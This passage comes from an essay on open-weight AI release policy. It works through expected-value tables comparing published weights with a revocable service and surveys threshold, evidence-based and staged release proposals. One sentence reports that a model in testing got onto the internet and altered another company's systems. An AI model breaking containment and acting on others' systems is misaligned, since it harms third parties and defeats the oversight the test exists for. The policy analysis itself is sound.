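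| Case | Harmless model (90%) | Harmful model (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | 5 × 10 = 50 | 50 − 5 × 150 = −700 | 45 − 70 = −25 |
| Service, and withdrawal ends the harm | 50 | 10 − 150 = −140 | 45 − 14 = 31 |
| Service, but half the harm continues after withdrawal | 50 | −140 − 4 × 75 = −440 | 45 − 44 = 1 |
| Service, but recognition takes three years | 50 | 30 − 3 × 150 = −420 | 45 − 42 = 3 |

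If withdrawal ends the harm, the service is worth 31 and publication is worth −25, a difference of 56. The option value of being able to change course is only 31, because a developer that had to commit permanently could choose never to offer the model, which is worth 0.

In the third case, withdrawal ends the benefit, but half the harm continues because attackers move to another model. This reduces the value of the service from 31 to 1. If a share s of the harm continues, the service is worth 31 − 60s, so it breaks even when s is about 52%. Above about 93%, withdrawal does more harm than good, because honest users lose the model while nearly all the attackers carry on. The ability to revoke access is therefore worth less when attackers can more easily find a substitute.

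Substitutes also reduce the harm that publication adds. If the other model was available from the start, half the harm would have happened even if the developer had released nothing. If we count only the added harm, publication is worth 12.5 instead of −25, and the service is worth 38.5. The service is still better, but by 26 instead of 56. A good substitute therefore weakens both the case against publishing a model and the case for keeping it revocable.

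Recognising the harm only after three years lowers the value of the service almost as much as having half the harm move to a substitute. A provider can do slightly better than in any of these cases if it can ban the harmful users without withdrawing the model. If it banned them all after a year and they had no substitute to move to, the service would be worth 35.

The example favors closed models in one respect, because it assumes that a service brings the same benefit as published weights. People who need privacy or independence would get more from the weights. But to match the service's 31, publication would have to bring a benefit of 21.2 a year, more than twice the benefit assumed.

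#### Whether waiting teaches anything

Option value depends on learning, and some things are hard to learn without publishing the weights. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, distinguish information that arrives whether or not a project goes ahead from information that only the project can provide. For example, an oil company may have to drill to find out whether there is oil under the sea. In such cases, the prospect of learning is a reason to start, at least on a small scale.

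Open weights involve both kinds of information. A developer can remove the safeguards itself, as Thinking Machines did, and learn what an attacker could get from the model without publishing anything. It is much harder to predict from inside a company what millions of people will build with the weights, whether helpful or harmful. A hosted service is roughly like an exploratory well, since it reveals a lot about how people use the model while the developer can still withdraw it.

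Fisher and Hanemann also emphasise that an irreversible action can still be worth taking. If the chance of harm in the example were 1% instead of 10%, publishing the model would be worth 42.5, and a developer could reasonably publish it if the weights brought enough extra benefit.

### When to withhold a release

People who have thought carefully about this still disagree about when to withhold weights. Some would restrict every model above a danger threshold, some would require strong evidence before blocking a release, and others would open access in stages.

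#### Restriction above a threshold

Toh and Jain would keep small models for learning open but never allow the most capable systems to be publicly downloadable. They want independent bodies to place each system in one of three tiers according to its capability, its autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and its purpose and safety record. If these criteria point to different tiers, the highest applies. An agent that works for long periods with authority over external actions could therefore be placed in a higher tier than its capability alone would suggest. This seems right for a finished agent but is hard to apply to weights, because anyone can connect them to a harness that gives the model more autonomy.

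MacCarthy would ban models that fail a safety assessment, and objects that the US government's voluntary reviews apparently excluded open-weight models. During a test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy sees no reason to test that version less rigorously.

Özcan and colleagues want developers to openly release a model only when there is credible evidence that they can effectively mitigate its risks. They warn that the absence of a catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety, and that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake.

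#### Strong evidence before blocking

Buytaert argues that the government should block a release only if it can show with clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. Catastrophic here means mass casualties or something comparable, which excludes fraud and ordinary abuse. In July 2026, Buytaert had seen no public evidence that any open model met this standard but thought one eventually would. According to Toh and Jain, a 2024 US government report similarly concluded that the evidence didn't yet justify restrictions, and it recommended building the capacity to monitor the risks.

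Requiring evidence that blocking would help is sensible, because it forces the government to consider substitutes. The weakness is that some of the best evidence comes from real misuse, which for open weights can happen only after publication. Buytaert would also compare a new model with tools that people can already access, so the baseline could move with every release.

In the example, publication breaks even at a 6.7% chance of harm. If the true chance were 40%, publishing would be worth −250, yet a government that demanded clear evidence of danger might still have to allow it. If the true chance were 1%, a government that demanded clear evidence of safety might block a release worth 42.5. Wrongly allowing a release is far worse here than wrongly blocking one because the possible loss is so much larger than the possible benefit, but it might not be if the possible harm were smaller.

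#### Opening in stages

Thinking Machines proposes a staged release in which the developer chooses the most open option that the evidence supports at each step. For example, the developer could let users fine-tune the model on its servers before publishing the weights. Users would get most of the benefits of open weights, and the developer could still monitor use and revoke access. A model that is too dangerous to publish today may become safe enough later as defences improve.

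In the example, a service is worth offering if the chance of harm is below about 26%, but weights are worth publishing only if it is below 6.7%. Staged release therefore lets people use models whose weights would be too risky to publish. Thinking Machines admits that it hasn't yet worked out what evidence should justify the next step or what should stop it.

In Commey's model, early access to the weights gives defenders a real head start only if they deploy protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders take three months on average to deploy and attackers take 1.05 years on average to find a substitute, a defender's chance of deploying in time is about 57% with three months of early access and 74% with six. Longer early access can't raise that chance above 81%, because attackers will sometimes find a substitute first.

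All three approaches would probably have allowed Inkling's release, since similar models were already public. They differ on the first open model with a dangerous new ability. If that model could break into ordinary companies' systems, Buytaert's test would allow publication, because the harm wouldn't be catastrophic. Toh and Jain would probably keep the weights closed for good, and Thinking Machines might publish them after the companies had time to repair their systems.
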